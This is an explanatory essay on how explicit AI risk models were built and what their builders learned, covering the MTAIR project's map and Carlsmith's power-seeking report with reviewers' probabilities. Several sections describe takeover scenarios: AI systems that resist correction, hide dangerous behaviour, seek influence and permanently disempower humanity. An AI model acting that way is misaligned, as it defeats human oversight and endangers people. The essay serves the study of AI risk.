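# What builders of explicit AI risk models reported learning from building them

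## What an explicit AI risk model is and what it can be used for

An explicit AI risk model is a written set of claims about how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, showing how the claims depend on each other and usually giving each a probability. Arguments about these risks are spread across many books, papers and blog posts, whose authors start from different assumptions and often leave them unstated. A reader can see that two writers disagree and still not know which claims they disagree about. Anyone who builds a model has to write down each claim, which other claims it depends on, and how likely it is.

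Much of the experience with this kind of work comes from two projects. One is the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which began publishing a map of the hypotheses and disputes in the AI risk debate in July 2021. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) presented the map as a preliminary version of a software model that could hold probabilities. In its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (June 2022), the team said it had started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

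The other project began with Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. He raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Open Philanthropy asked researchers and academics to review the report and give their own probabilities. In December 2021, Carlsmith published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication.

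### A model with three claims

Suppose someone fears that companies will lose control of an advanced AI system some time before 2070. Written out, the fear might come to the following (an illustration, coarser than the published models):

1. Companies become able to build AI systems that carry out long plans without supervision.
2. At least one company puts such a system to use although it has aims that its makers did not intend.
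3. People fail to regain control of that system, and a catastrophe follows.

The second claim can only be true if the first is, and the third only if both are. Each number after the first is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of a claim on the supposition that certain other claims hold. Ruth, who is fairly relaxed about the matter, gives 80% to the first claim. Supposing it true, she gives 50% to the second, and supposing both true she gives 10% to the third. Picture a hundred equally likely futures. Companies can build the systems in 80 of them. In half of those, so in 40, a company puts one with unintended aims to use, and in a tenth of the 40, so in 4, people never regain control. Ruth's answer is 4%. The general rule is

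P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

where the upright bar means "given".

Conditional probabilities are harder to estimate than they look. To estimate the third number, Ruth has to imagine that a company has already released a system with unintended aims, which should change her opinion of how well companies catch such faults. Carlsmith listed failing to make this adjustment among the possible biases of arguments with many steps.

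Two more people now fill in the same model.

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Claim 2, given claim 1 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Claim 3, given claims 1 and 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 4% | 4% | 36% |

Ruth and Omar both report 4% but disagree on every estimate behind it. Omar doubts that the systems will be built or that a company would release one with unintended aims, but he is more pessimistic than Ruth about recovering if one does. If companies learn to build the systems, Ruth's figure rises to 5% and Omar's to 10%. If a company then puts one with unintended aims to use, Ruth's rises to 10% and Omar's to 50%. Ruth and Lena are much further apart, at 4% and 36%, but they differ on only one of the underlying estimates.

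All three totals are point estimates, meaning single probabilities with no range around them. If Ruth gave her entries reasonable ranges of 60–90%, 30–70% and 5–30%, their product would range from about 1% to 19%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. A modeller can also draw each entry at random from its range many times. This gives a somewhat narrower spread, because the entries are seldom all very low or all very high at once, though Carlsmith noted that it misses some of the correlations between premises.

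A chain is the simplest layout. Larger models are often influence diagrams, which show uncertain quantities and decisions connected by arrows. An arrow from one to another means that someone who learned about the first would revise the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For instance, competition between companies could affect claim 2, through rushed releases, and claim 3, through reluctance to switch off a profitable system, so it would get its own place in the diagram, with an arrow to each claim.

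For events with no track record, a model's numbers have to come from people. Elicitation means using structured procedures to get judgements or probabilities from experts. The MTAIR team noted in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that asking experts when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive helps little if they mean different things by the phrase, or if some reject the concept.

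Ruth, Omar and Lena all take what forecasters call the inside view, meaning that they reason from a detailed account of how an event would happen. Someone taking the outside view would instead look at the record of similar cases, such as how many past predictions of technological disaster came true by the date given, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Carlsmith mainly took the inside view, but he recorded an outside-view doubt about his own argument. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of that type generally turn out wrong. People also differ in how much they trust multi-step reasoning. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that in a 2023 exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants worried about AI gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments than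 the sceptics did. If that holds more widely, people worried about AI are already more receptive than sceptics to arguments built as a chain of premises.

### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would substantially change a person's overall conclusion. *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls a belief C a crux for another belief B if changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B.

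The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, used this idea to build a method for two people called double crux. For example, two people who disagree about whether pupils should wear school uniforms look for another statement that they also disagree about and that would settle the question for each of them. That statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. CFAR counts finding such a statement as progress even before anyone has checked it, because the two now agree on what would show one of them to be wrong.

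Claim 3 has this role for Ruth and Lena. If an experiment could show in advance whether people would permanently lose control of such a system, and the result did not change the other entries, it would close the gap of 32 percentage points between the two women. Both would move to 40% if people would lose control and to zero if they would not.

Settling claim 2 does much less to narrow the gap between them. If the claim is true, Ruth's estimate rises to 8% and Lena's to 72%, which doubles the gap to 64 points. If it is false, both estimates drop to zero. Ruth and Lena each think the two results are equally likely, so they should expect a gap of 32 points afterwards, the same as before. Settling a claim can therefore change both people's estimates a lot without reducing their disagreement on average.

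Some cruxes matter more than others, and researchers have tried to measure how much. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasting questions by their "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change a final estimate. An event that would transform someone's view but has almost no chance of happening scores low. The simplest version of such a measure is the average size of the change in percentage points. Claim 1 scores 1.6 points for Ruth, because she sees an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by 1 point and a 20% chance that it will fall by 4. Claim 3 scores 7.2 points, from a 10% chance of a 36-point rise and a 90% chance of a 4-point fall. In a chain like hers, the claim she considers least likely always scores highest.

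### A number for decisions, or the place where people part

One of the two uses of such a model is to produce a number that informs decisions. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by the MTAIR team, calls long-term forecasts about AI extremely unreliable, but argues that anyone who makes a decision on the subject has already implicitly assigned probabilities. This applies, for example, to a foundation that divides its budget between AI safety and pandemic prevention, or a government that decides how strictly to license AI developers.

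The other use of an explicit model is to find the specific claim people disagree about. Carlsmith put this use first. He wrote that pushing for a specific figure was not his main hope, and he offered numbers mostly because he thought they would convey his guesses better than phrases such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. The MTAIR team acknowledged that their conceptual model might turn out to be more valuable than the quantitative estimates.

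The two uses conflict because they require treating the same estimates differently. Someone who needs a single number has good reason to average them. If Ruth puts claim 3 at 10% and Lena puts it at 90%, the average is 50% and the product becomes 20%, which is a fair summary for an official who trusts both women equally. But neither woman believes the 20% figure, and the official can no longer see that they differ on only one claim.

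Locating the dispute requires keeping the model's entries separate and letting people redraw the model, because some disputes concern its structure. For example, a fourth person might expect catastrophe to come from people slowly surrendering decisions to systems that do exactly what their makers intended, which none of the three claims covers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes that people with different models put probabilities on each other's models, then ask whether they disagree about the items, their weights or the correlations between them. This process is slow and need not produce a number.

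### What would count as evidence for each use

The natural standard for the first use is calibration, which means that about a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gives 20% should happen. A forecast of catastrophe by 2070 can hardly be tested this way, because the event happens at most once, and if it does, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would not settle much either. Ruth gave that outcome 96% and Lena 64%, so it would favour Ruth's forecast by only 1.5 to 1.

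The evidence has to come from something that can be observed sooner. Forecasters could show good calibration on related questions that resolve within a few years, although success over five years may not carry over to fifty. Or people who have worked separately, or who have studied one another's reasons, could arrive at similar estimates. Such convergence is weaker evidence than calibration. Ruth and Omar both arrive at 4% by accident, which is why the entries should agree as well as the product. People who mostly talk to each other may also agree for social reasons. Carlsmith raised this worry about his own friends and colleagues, most of whom were already concerned about AI.

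An estimate meant for decisions should at least stay roughly the same each time the same person gives it. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient at the time.

The second use works best when disagreement is concentrated in a few claims. This is easy to check in a chain, where entries are multiplied, because the ratio between two people's totals equals the product of the ratios between their entries. Lena's total is nine times Ruth's because one of her three entries is nine times Ruth's and the other two are the same. If all three entries had instead differed by a factor of about 2.1 in the same direction, their totals would still be about nine times apart, but the model would not show which claim to investigate first.

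A concentrated disagreement can still be a misunderstanding. Ruth may think engineers have regained control of a system if they contain it within a year, while Lena may think so only if no copy of it survives anywhere. Carlsmith warned that people who dispute one of his premises may be interpreting it differently, and CFAR has found that disputes often disappear once the parties remove an ambiguity. Discovering such a misunderstanding would count in favour of the second use, even though neither party had learned anything new about AI.

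The harder requirement is that people change their minds when the claims in question are settled. Lena might accept good evidence that people can regain control, cut her third entry to 10%, then think of another route to disaster and stay near 36% overall. In that case claim 3 was never her crux, whatever the table showed, and she had fitted her entries to a conclusion she held on other grounds. Detecting this requires a second round of questions to the same people after the evidence has come in.

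## The MTAIR project's map and its unfinished numbers

The MTAIR team hoped to use one model both to map the disputed claims about catastrophic AI risk and to calculate how likely various catastrophes are, using probabilities from experts. They published the map in 2021 and 2022, but do not appear to have published any experts' probabilities for it. In 2021 they explained that experts meant different things by the terms their questions would have to use, and that they had to deal with this problem before collecting probabilities.

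### From one diagram to a software model

The project grew out of a diagram that two AI safety researchers, Cottier and Shah, published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). They observed that writers had put forward many arguments for AI risk but had done much less to clarify why someone might favour one over another. They drew a box for each hypothesis they thought was important and controversial. The boxes covered questions such as whether current machine learning methods will scale up to human-level AI, and whether people could recognise a catastrophic failure before it happened. Arrows showed which hypotheses favoured or disfavoured particular arguments, research approaches and scenarios.

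The diagram left out several premises that its authors considered important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This saved space, but an outsider who rejects that thesis cannot find the disagreement on the diagram.

Readers commenting on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* pointed out other gaps in its diagram, which had no box for when human-level AI will arrive or for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. When someone asked why a particular arrow was there, one of the two authors replied that he could not be certain of the original reason, because months had passed and he had not written it down in detail.

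In October 2021 another reader described using the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies. While numbering and renaming the boxes to make them easier to cite, the reader noticed that some arrows seemed to be missing. For example, if AI arrives as a collection of useful services instead of a single agent, those services ought to help people correct mistakes as they go, but no arrow connected the boxes for these two ideas. The reader then began rebuilding the diagram in software for belief networks, as a first step towards assigning probabilities, and asked whether a newer version existed.

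A newer version did exist. MTAIR had begun at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" The laboratory paid for one year of work. Members from elsewhere volunteered and carried on afterwards with some support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the laboratory led the project. Cottier joined the team, and Shah gave feedback on its posts. Members wrote separate parts of the map, relying mainly on the published literature and their own understanding of the debate, and outside researchers commented on the work.

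Manheim introduced the series of eight posts in July 2021. The series opens with an introduction and closes with a post on elicitation. The six posts in between describe parts of the map: arguments by analogy, paths to advanced AI, the speed of the transition, learned optimisation, safety research, and failure modes. The team wanted the posts to inform other researchers and attract their criticism, which it counted as a form of elicitation. In June 2022 the team collected the material in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in much the same order.

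### How the map works

The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models. An oval usually stands for a variable, such as a disputed hypothesis. A rectangle with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller diagram. Small squares combine claims using AND, OR and NOT.

The inputs, on the left of the map, include progress in computer hardware and neuroscience, the race between developers, and general arguments about the nature of intelligence. They feed into modules on how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive and what would happen next. HLMI is roughly AI that can do almost all the intellectual work that people do. Safety agendas, which are research programmes to make advanced AI safe, are along the top. The map's main outputs, the failure modes, are at the bottom right.

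As in influence diagrams generally, arrows on the map can represent evidence as well as causes. Human evolution has no causal effect on computers, but someone who believes evolution reached general intelligence through a few simple changes may expect AI to advance quickly. The team therefore drew arrows from arguments by analogy to forecasts. The arrows never form a loop, so a calculation can start from the inputs and work through to the failure modes.

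For the quantitative stage, the team planned to let users enter the estimates of some of the experts, a weighted average of all the experts' estimates, or their own guesses. The program would then draw values at random many times to produce a range of results. The team thought this could help even people who did not accept the results as forecasts. For example, someone choosing between alignment strategies could see how the value of each one changes if hardware improves faster than expected.

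A more standard choice would have been a Bayesian network, in which every variable has a table of probabilities covering each combination of its inputs. These tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. If a variable and its four inputs each have three possible values, the table needs 3 × 3⁴ = 243 entries, which an expert would have to supply. A team member gave the size of these tables as one reason for preferring Analytica, where a formula can replace the table. Another reason was that Analytica let the team leave parts of the model undefined until later.

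Analytica's drawback is that it calculates only in the direction of the arrows. If AI advanced very suddenly, a user could enter that fact in a Bayesian network, and the network would raise the probability of the earlier events that might explain it. Analytica cannot do this unless the modeller adds the dependence explicitly.

### One path through the map

When the team introduced the map, it used one path to show how disagreements connect. The path starts with whether HLMI will be agentive, meaning that it acts in pursuit of goals. An agentive system is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate dispute, and the answer partly determines how fast "takeoff" could be, the period when AI and the economy speed up after HLMI arrives. Takeoff speed in turn affects the probability of catastrophe.

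People who agree at one point on this path can disagree at the next. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Sammy Martin and Eth compared the outputs of four views. Two of the views include an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. In one of these, capabilities also jump around the time HLMI arrives, growth accelerates without any significant intermediate doublings of the economy, and HLMI is not widely distributed. In the other, capabilities don't jump, the economy goes through complete doublings of about a year each on the way, and many parties have HLMI.

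The remaining two views, those of the economist Robin Hanson and of a general sceptic, involve no intelligence explosion. In Hanson's view, the economy still comes to double every few weeks or months, while in the sceptic's it takes years or longer to double. People who reject an intelligence explosion can therefore differ widely on how fast they expect change to be.

In *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, Cottier, Eth and Martin described how speed affects the danger. One effect is on the time available to correct mistakes. If an HLMI system resists correction, people have to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it before the system becomes too capable. This is harder if the system hides its behaviour, and harder still if its capabilities grow quickly.

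Speed also affects whether one group can gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overcome any opposition. The team included a simple version in which the leading project outgrows everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project starts with 1% of the world economy and that the other 99% stands still. The project needs log₂(99), or about 6.6, doublings to match the rest of the world. That takes under seven months if it doubles every month, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every year. A one-year lead over its nearest rival would be enough in the first case and far too short in the second.

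The team treated half of the world economy as an upper bound on the advantage a project would need. Historical leaders have taken over countries with much less by manipulating political systems, so Cottier, Eth and Martin kept a very wide uncertainty range for the advantage needed. This weakens the link between takeoff speed and catastrophe, because an AI system good at manipulation might not need rapid economic growth.

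Whether HLMI is agentive matters again in the map's module for influence-seeking behaviour, meaning that a system increases its ability to manipulate people because this helps it achieve other goals. An agentive system is more likely to do this. The map counts HLMI as catastrophically misaligned if the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage and has interests that would lead it to cause an existential catastrophe. Either the AI system or the people who control it may be at fault.

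Someone who doubts that HLMI will be agentive does not escape every failure mode, however. The map also has three forms of "loss of control", in which no single group gains a decisive advantage:

- In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation gradually goes off course in a way that nobody can reverse.
- In a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and collectively take power from people.
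- In "extreme Moloch", AI systems do what their users want, but competition between users destroys most of what people value.

Only the correlated automation failure requires influence-seeking. A slower takeoff does not remove the danger either. It makes a decisive advantage for one project less likely, and all three forms of loss of control require that no project has such an advantage. One answer on the MTAIR map can therefore make one disaster less likely and another more likely, whereas in the three-claim model that Ruth, Omar and Lena filled in, a low probability for any claim reduces the total.

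Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledged that the logic in this part of the map was "more binary than we think is justified". They had ignored the possibilities that people might recover after temporarily losing control and that some HLMI systems would be aligned and others not. The outputs are points of no return, from which catastrophe is very likely, because the team thought the catastrophe itself could take too many forms to model in detail. The module on whether HLMI will be agentive was still unfinished, and the series did not cover it. The team could therefore show how that dispute connects to catastrophe, but it had not yet published its own account of what the dispute depends on.

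### Why the probabilities had to wait

When experts agree on how the uncertain quantities are related, a modeller can show them a diagram, correct it, ask for a probability distribution for each variable and run the calculation. The team argued in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that this would not be enough for AI risk, because the experts might not be answering the same question.

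Its example was the term "mesa-optimizer", which means a learned AI system that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one its makers trained it on. Cottier and Shah's diagram had a box for the possibility that an optimisation process produces another optimiser. They illustrated this with natural selection, which favours reproductive success but produced humans, who pursue pleasure even when it does not help them reproduce.

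Researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. Suppose one researcher counts any trained network that compares possible moves internally, and another counts only systems with lasting aims of their own. They might put the probability that mesa-optimizers will emerge at 90% and 10%, even though they expect the same systems to be built. The average of 50% would then not estimate the probability of mesa-optimizers under either definition.

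The team also thought that people who were not already worried about mesa-optimizers would probably be unable to give a useful answer, because they would not know what the unclear term meant. A survey would then depend mainly on people who were already worried. Its result could look like expert opinion about a risk while partly reflecting who had learned the vocabulary.

Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore worked on ways of finding out what experts mean before asking them for numbers. The main one was pile sorting, which they adapted from sociology and anthropology. Participants receive cards with terms from AI and AI safety, and group them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms. They talk about their reasons and doubts as they go. They can add a card if something is missing, or copy a card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks why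 certain cards are together, how the groups relate to each other, and whether other people would agree.

The advantage of this method is that the interviewer does not impose a structure at the start. Anyone writing a questionnaire about mesa-optimizers has to assume that the category makes sense. In a pile sort, one person might put the "mesa-optimizer" card next to "deception", another might put it next to "evolution", and a third might set it aside because it means nothing to them (an invented example). Each session produces a final arrangement of cards and a set of notes, which the team planned to compare across experts to see where their concepts differed.

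The MTAIR team had not worked out how to summarise the results of its pile sorts. Researchers who use pile sorts often count how many participants put two items in the same pile, then look for clusters. This method works well if everyone has the same cards and puts each in one place. The MTAIR version let people copy and invent cards, so two participants could finish with different sets. They could also put the same two cards together for opposite reasons, which would only be clear from the conversation. The team reported that existing methods of analysis were mostly for clearer questions and simpler sorts, and that it knew no clear way to present its results except long qualitative discussion. This was a serious obstacle because the project needed variables precise enough to assign probabilities to.

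Choosing the experts was difficult too. The team thought AI safety researchers were the right people to clarify the field's concepts, but that machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists might be better suited to other questions. It also suspected that generalist forecasters might be better than specialists at giving probabilities. The team considered having specialists propose ways of thinking about a problem and forecasters estimate the numbers, but left this for a later stage.

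Later work supports the concern that a map drawn from published sources will miss part of the debate. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of AI safety experts, named MTAIR as an example of learning from the literature, but noted that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Many respondents held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than he or she had expected.

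### Disagreements about structure and disagreements about numbers

The team wanted its model to separate two kinds of disagreement among experts. In the first, experts give different estimates of the same quantity. For example, one person may be 50% confident that AI far beyond human ability will exist by 2030, while another is 90% confident that it will not exist before 2050. These two people can use the same model with different numbers. In the second kind, experts start from different assumptions about how things work, and a single model may not suit them all. The team's example was the disagreement between those who claim that AI will be aligned by default and those who claim that vanishingly few possible AI systems are aligned.

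The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. The claims about alignment could both be true, because they may refer to different sets of AI systems. Someone who expects alignment by default is probably thinking about the systems that companies are likely to train, while someone who says that vanishingly few are aligned may be thinking about every system that could exist. Before treating the claims as rival estimates of the share of systems that are aligned, a modeller has to decide which set of systems the model is about, and that decision is itself part of the dispute.

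*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses three debates about AI risk, divides disagreements more finely. People who disagree about forecasts can revise them as evidence accumulates, and research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. Disagreements about definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. On this account, the MTAIR team was right to deal with definitions separately, because better forecasting would not have settled what a mesa-optimizer is.

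The team still intended to represent both structural and numerical disagreements as probabilities by default. It reasoned that a decision-maker should consider several viewpoints, since an unresolved debate is also a form of uncertainty. Suppose an official gives 70% to a model in which the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and 30% to a rival model in which it is 40%. The combined figure is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%, and 12 of those percentage points come from the model the official thinks is less likely to be right. Improving the estimates inside the favoured model would therefore hardly change the result, while a small change in the weights would change it a good deal.

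The team used the term "meta-uncertainties" for considerations that should affect decisions based on the model but don't correspond to any particular question in it. These include the poor reliability of long-term forecasts, possible faults in the elicitation or the model's structure, a bad choice of comparison cases, cognitive biases, and things nobody has thought of. If long-term forecasting is very unreliable, the team could place less confidence in all of the model's conclusions, but it did not say how much less. The team planned to represent an expert's confidence in a single estimate separately, as a distribution over possible probabilities. An expert who says 10%, for instance, might consider anything from 2% to 30% reasonable.

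These difficulties also arise outside MTAIR. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, notes that both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters are often in dispute.

### What the team finished and what it reported learning

The published statements about the original map show the following state of the work.

| Part of the project | What the team planned | Last state that members reported |
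|---|---|---|
| Qualitative map | Cover the main hypotheses and disputes | Published, with some modules incomplete |
| Pile sorting | Compare the concepts of different experts | Tested within the team, but not with outside experts |
| Experts' probabilities | Collect estimates for the variables | Mostly not begun in 2021 |
| Interactive dashboard | Let users enter their own numbers | Built, but not shown in the 2021 posts |
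| Model files | Share them publicly or on request | Available privately |

Outside experts influenced the map by commenting on drafts and posts, and the team described its 2022 report as the result of an extensive literature review and engagement with experts. This kind of input differs from a structured procedure in which each expert answers the same questions. The 2022 report's abstract describes software that can take in probability estimates but lists no elicited probabilities among the project's results.

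Englander gave the most concrete account of the software in a reply to a reader of the 2021 posts. Users could expand and collapse the diagram, enter their own numbers to get updated results, and read explanations of individual items, though some explanations were still missing. He wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative part or started the formal elicitation.

Limited funding and staff may have contributed to the delay, along with the difficulty of the concepts. Englander added that the project could use more funding and interns, and that nobody had sufficiently examined quite a few areas because everyone was busy with other parts of the model. The laboratory's funding had lasted one year, and many members were volunteers. The published record does not show whether a larger team would have produced the numbers or only found more terms that needed clarifying.

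The software also limited who could work with the model. The free version of Analytica ran only on Windows and let people view the full map, but editing it required an expensive licence. Englander described the web version as clunky and buggy, though he expected a better one soon. A team member later told a reader that the model was available privately. The team does not appear to have released the full model publicly, so outsiders could criticise the diagrams in the posts but could not easily change an assumption and see the effect.

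Much of what the team wrote about elicitation was a plan or a hope, but it did report some lessons from building the map. The most specific came from drawing the arrows that connected safety agendas to the rest of the map, which required no probabilities. To connect an agenda, the modellers had to know what success would look like, which part of the alignment problem it would solve, and how that would reduce the risk. For many agendas they could not find clear answers. Cottier, Eth and Martin wrote that in many cases they were still trying to understand how an agenda was supposed to work, and that their treatment of the agendas was only approximate.

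A team member also reported that dividing the problem into parts had worked, with most of the benefits of a Bayesian network, but that removing overlap between the parts was still tricky. Overlap matters more once a model has numbers. If two modules both include the effect of competition between companies, a reader of the diagram can notice the repetition, but a calculation may count it twice.

The team's view that experts must agree on meanings before giving probabilities is less certain. It drew on the team's reading of earlier elicitation projects and on internal tests. Without sessions with outside experts, nobody could check whether pile sorting reduces misunderstandings or whether experts would give more consistent probabilities after taking part.

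The same caution applies to the remark that the conceptual model might prove more valuable than the estimates. The team raised this as a possibility in 2021, before it had any estimates to compare with the map. In the same sentence, it said that the conceptual elicitations it was planning might not provide useful understanding either. It called this a critical question and hoped that feedback from its own members, outside advisers and decision-makers would resolve it. The team does not appear to have published such feedback. The remark therefore reflects the builders' early doubts about their numbers, not a conclusion they drew from trying them.

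None of the people most closely involved in the original map appears to have published a retrospective on it, including Manheim, Eth, Englander, Cottier, Martin, Issa Rice (who worked on the part about analogies) and Sam Clarke. Martin's online profile describes him as "formerly of the MTAIR project" but doesn't assess the project. Members of the team returned to numerical modelling in 2023, when they built a model on Carlsmith's premises.

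## How far apart the reviewers of the power-seeking report were

Carlsmith's model is much smaller than the MTAIR map. It is a single chain of six premises, each with a probability, so other people could easily substitute their own probabilities for his. Twelve people did so in reviews that they allowed Open Philanthropy to publish, and their highest overall estimate is nearly four million times their lowest. Two numbers from one reviewer account for most of that ratio. The other reviewers differ by much smaller factors, but on almost every premise.

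### The six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire that went to the reviewers, has these definitions:

- A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
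- It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- It has strategic awareness if those models are reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

An APS system has advanced capabilities, makes and carries out plans, and is strategically aware. Planning and strategic awareness do not imply ambition. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a human couch potato has both, and Carlsmith agreed. Carlsmith worried about systems that also far outperform people at tasks such as science or strategy, because even modest objectives might become dangerous when such a capable system pursues them.

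Each premise in the table assumes that the ones above it are true, and the last column multiplies Carlsmith's figures down to that row.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
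| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to develop APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for example by causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
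| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would adjust this up to allow for power-seeking scenarios in which some of the premises are false. According to the questionnaire, he gave a low-end estimate of about 0.1% and a high-end estimate of about 40% in a footnote to his report.

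Two of the terms are broader than they sound. There can be "incentives" to build a system that seeks power even if no one wants it to seek power. If people will buy tables and a carpenter can only make flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive, in this sense, to make flammable tables. An "existential catastrophe" is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, even if it kills no one.

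### How Open Philanthropy collected the reviews

Carlsmith's draft was public by 30 April 2021, when an early comment appeared on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He wrote it for an Open Philanthropy project called Worldview Investigations, but said the views in it were his own, not the organisation's. Reviews followed over the summer. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his answers 10 August and said they gave his views as of about July.

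Carlsmith published the first ten reviews on 16 December 2021, some with his replies between the reviewer's paragraphs. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he added reviews by superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with strong records on short-range questions. An academic economist also reviewed the draft but did not agree to publication in this format.

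Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Most of the other named reviewers have worked on AI risk or forecasting. One of the two anonymous reviewers was a software engineer on an AI research team, and the other was an academic computer scientist.

Carlsmith said Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views more pessimistic or more optimistic than his, and it wanted the best objections from both sides. Others, he said, were thoughtful people with different backgrounds, and a few answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He would have liked more reviews from mainstream machine learning researchers, but learning how they would react had not been a priority.

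Choosing reviewers partly because they disagreed was a sensible way to find objections, but it produced a wide spread of views, so the reviews are a poor guide to how common each view is.

The questionnaire briefly summarized each part of the report in turn, then asked the reviewers whether they found the argument persuasive and what probability they gave to the premise. Near the end it asked for an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. The instructions warned that some questions involved "imprecisely operationalized claims" and asked only for "a loose sense" of what the reviewer thought. A footnote explained that one way to interpret a probability below 10% is that the reviewer would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than win $10,000 if the event happens.

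The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's own figures, which probably pulled some answers towards his. Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's six figures, and for one of them he wrote, "I'll accept Joe's 40% here". Four of the twelve reviewers gave Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives. They may have reached that figure independently, or they may have accepted it because they had no strong objection.

### The reviewers' figures

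The next table gives the probabilities Carlsmith listed in the public spreadsheet with the reviews, ordered from lowest to highest overall estimate. A dash means the reviewer gave no figure for that premise.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
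| Anonymous 2 | >99% (unclear) | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (unclear) | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
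| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | – | – | >77% |

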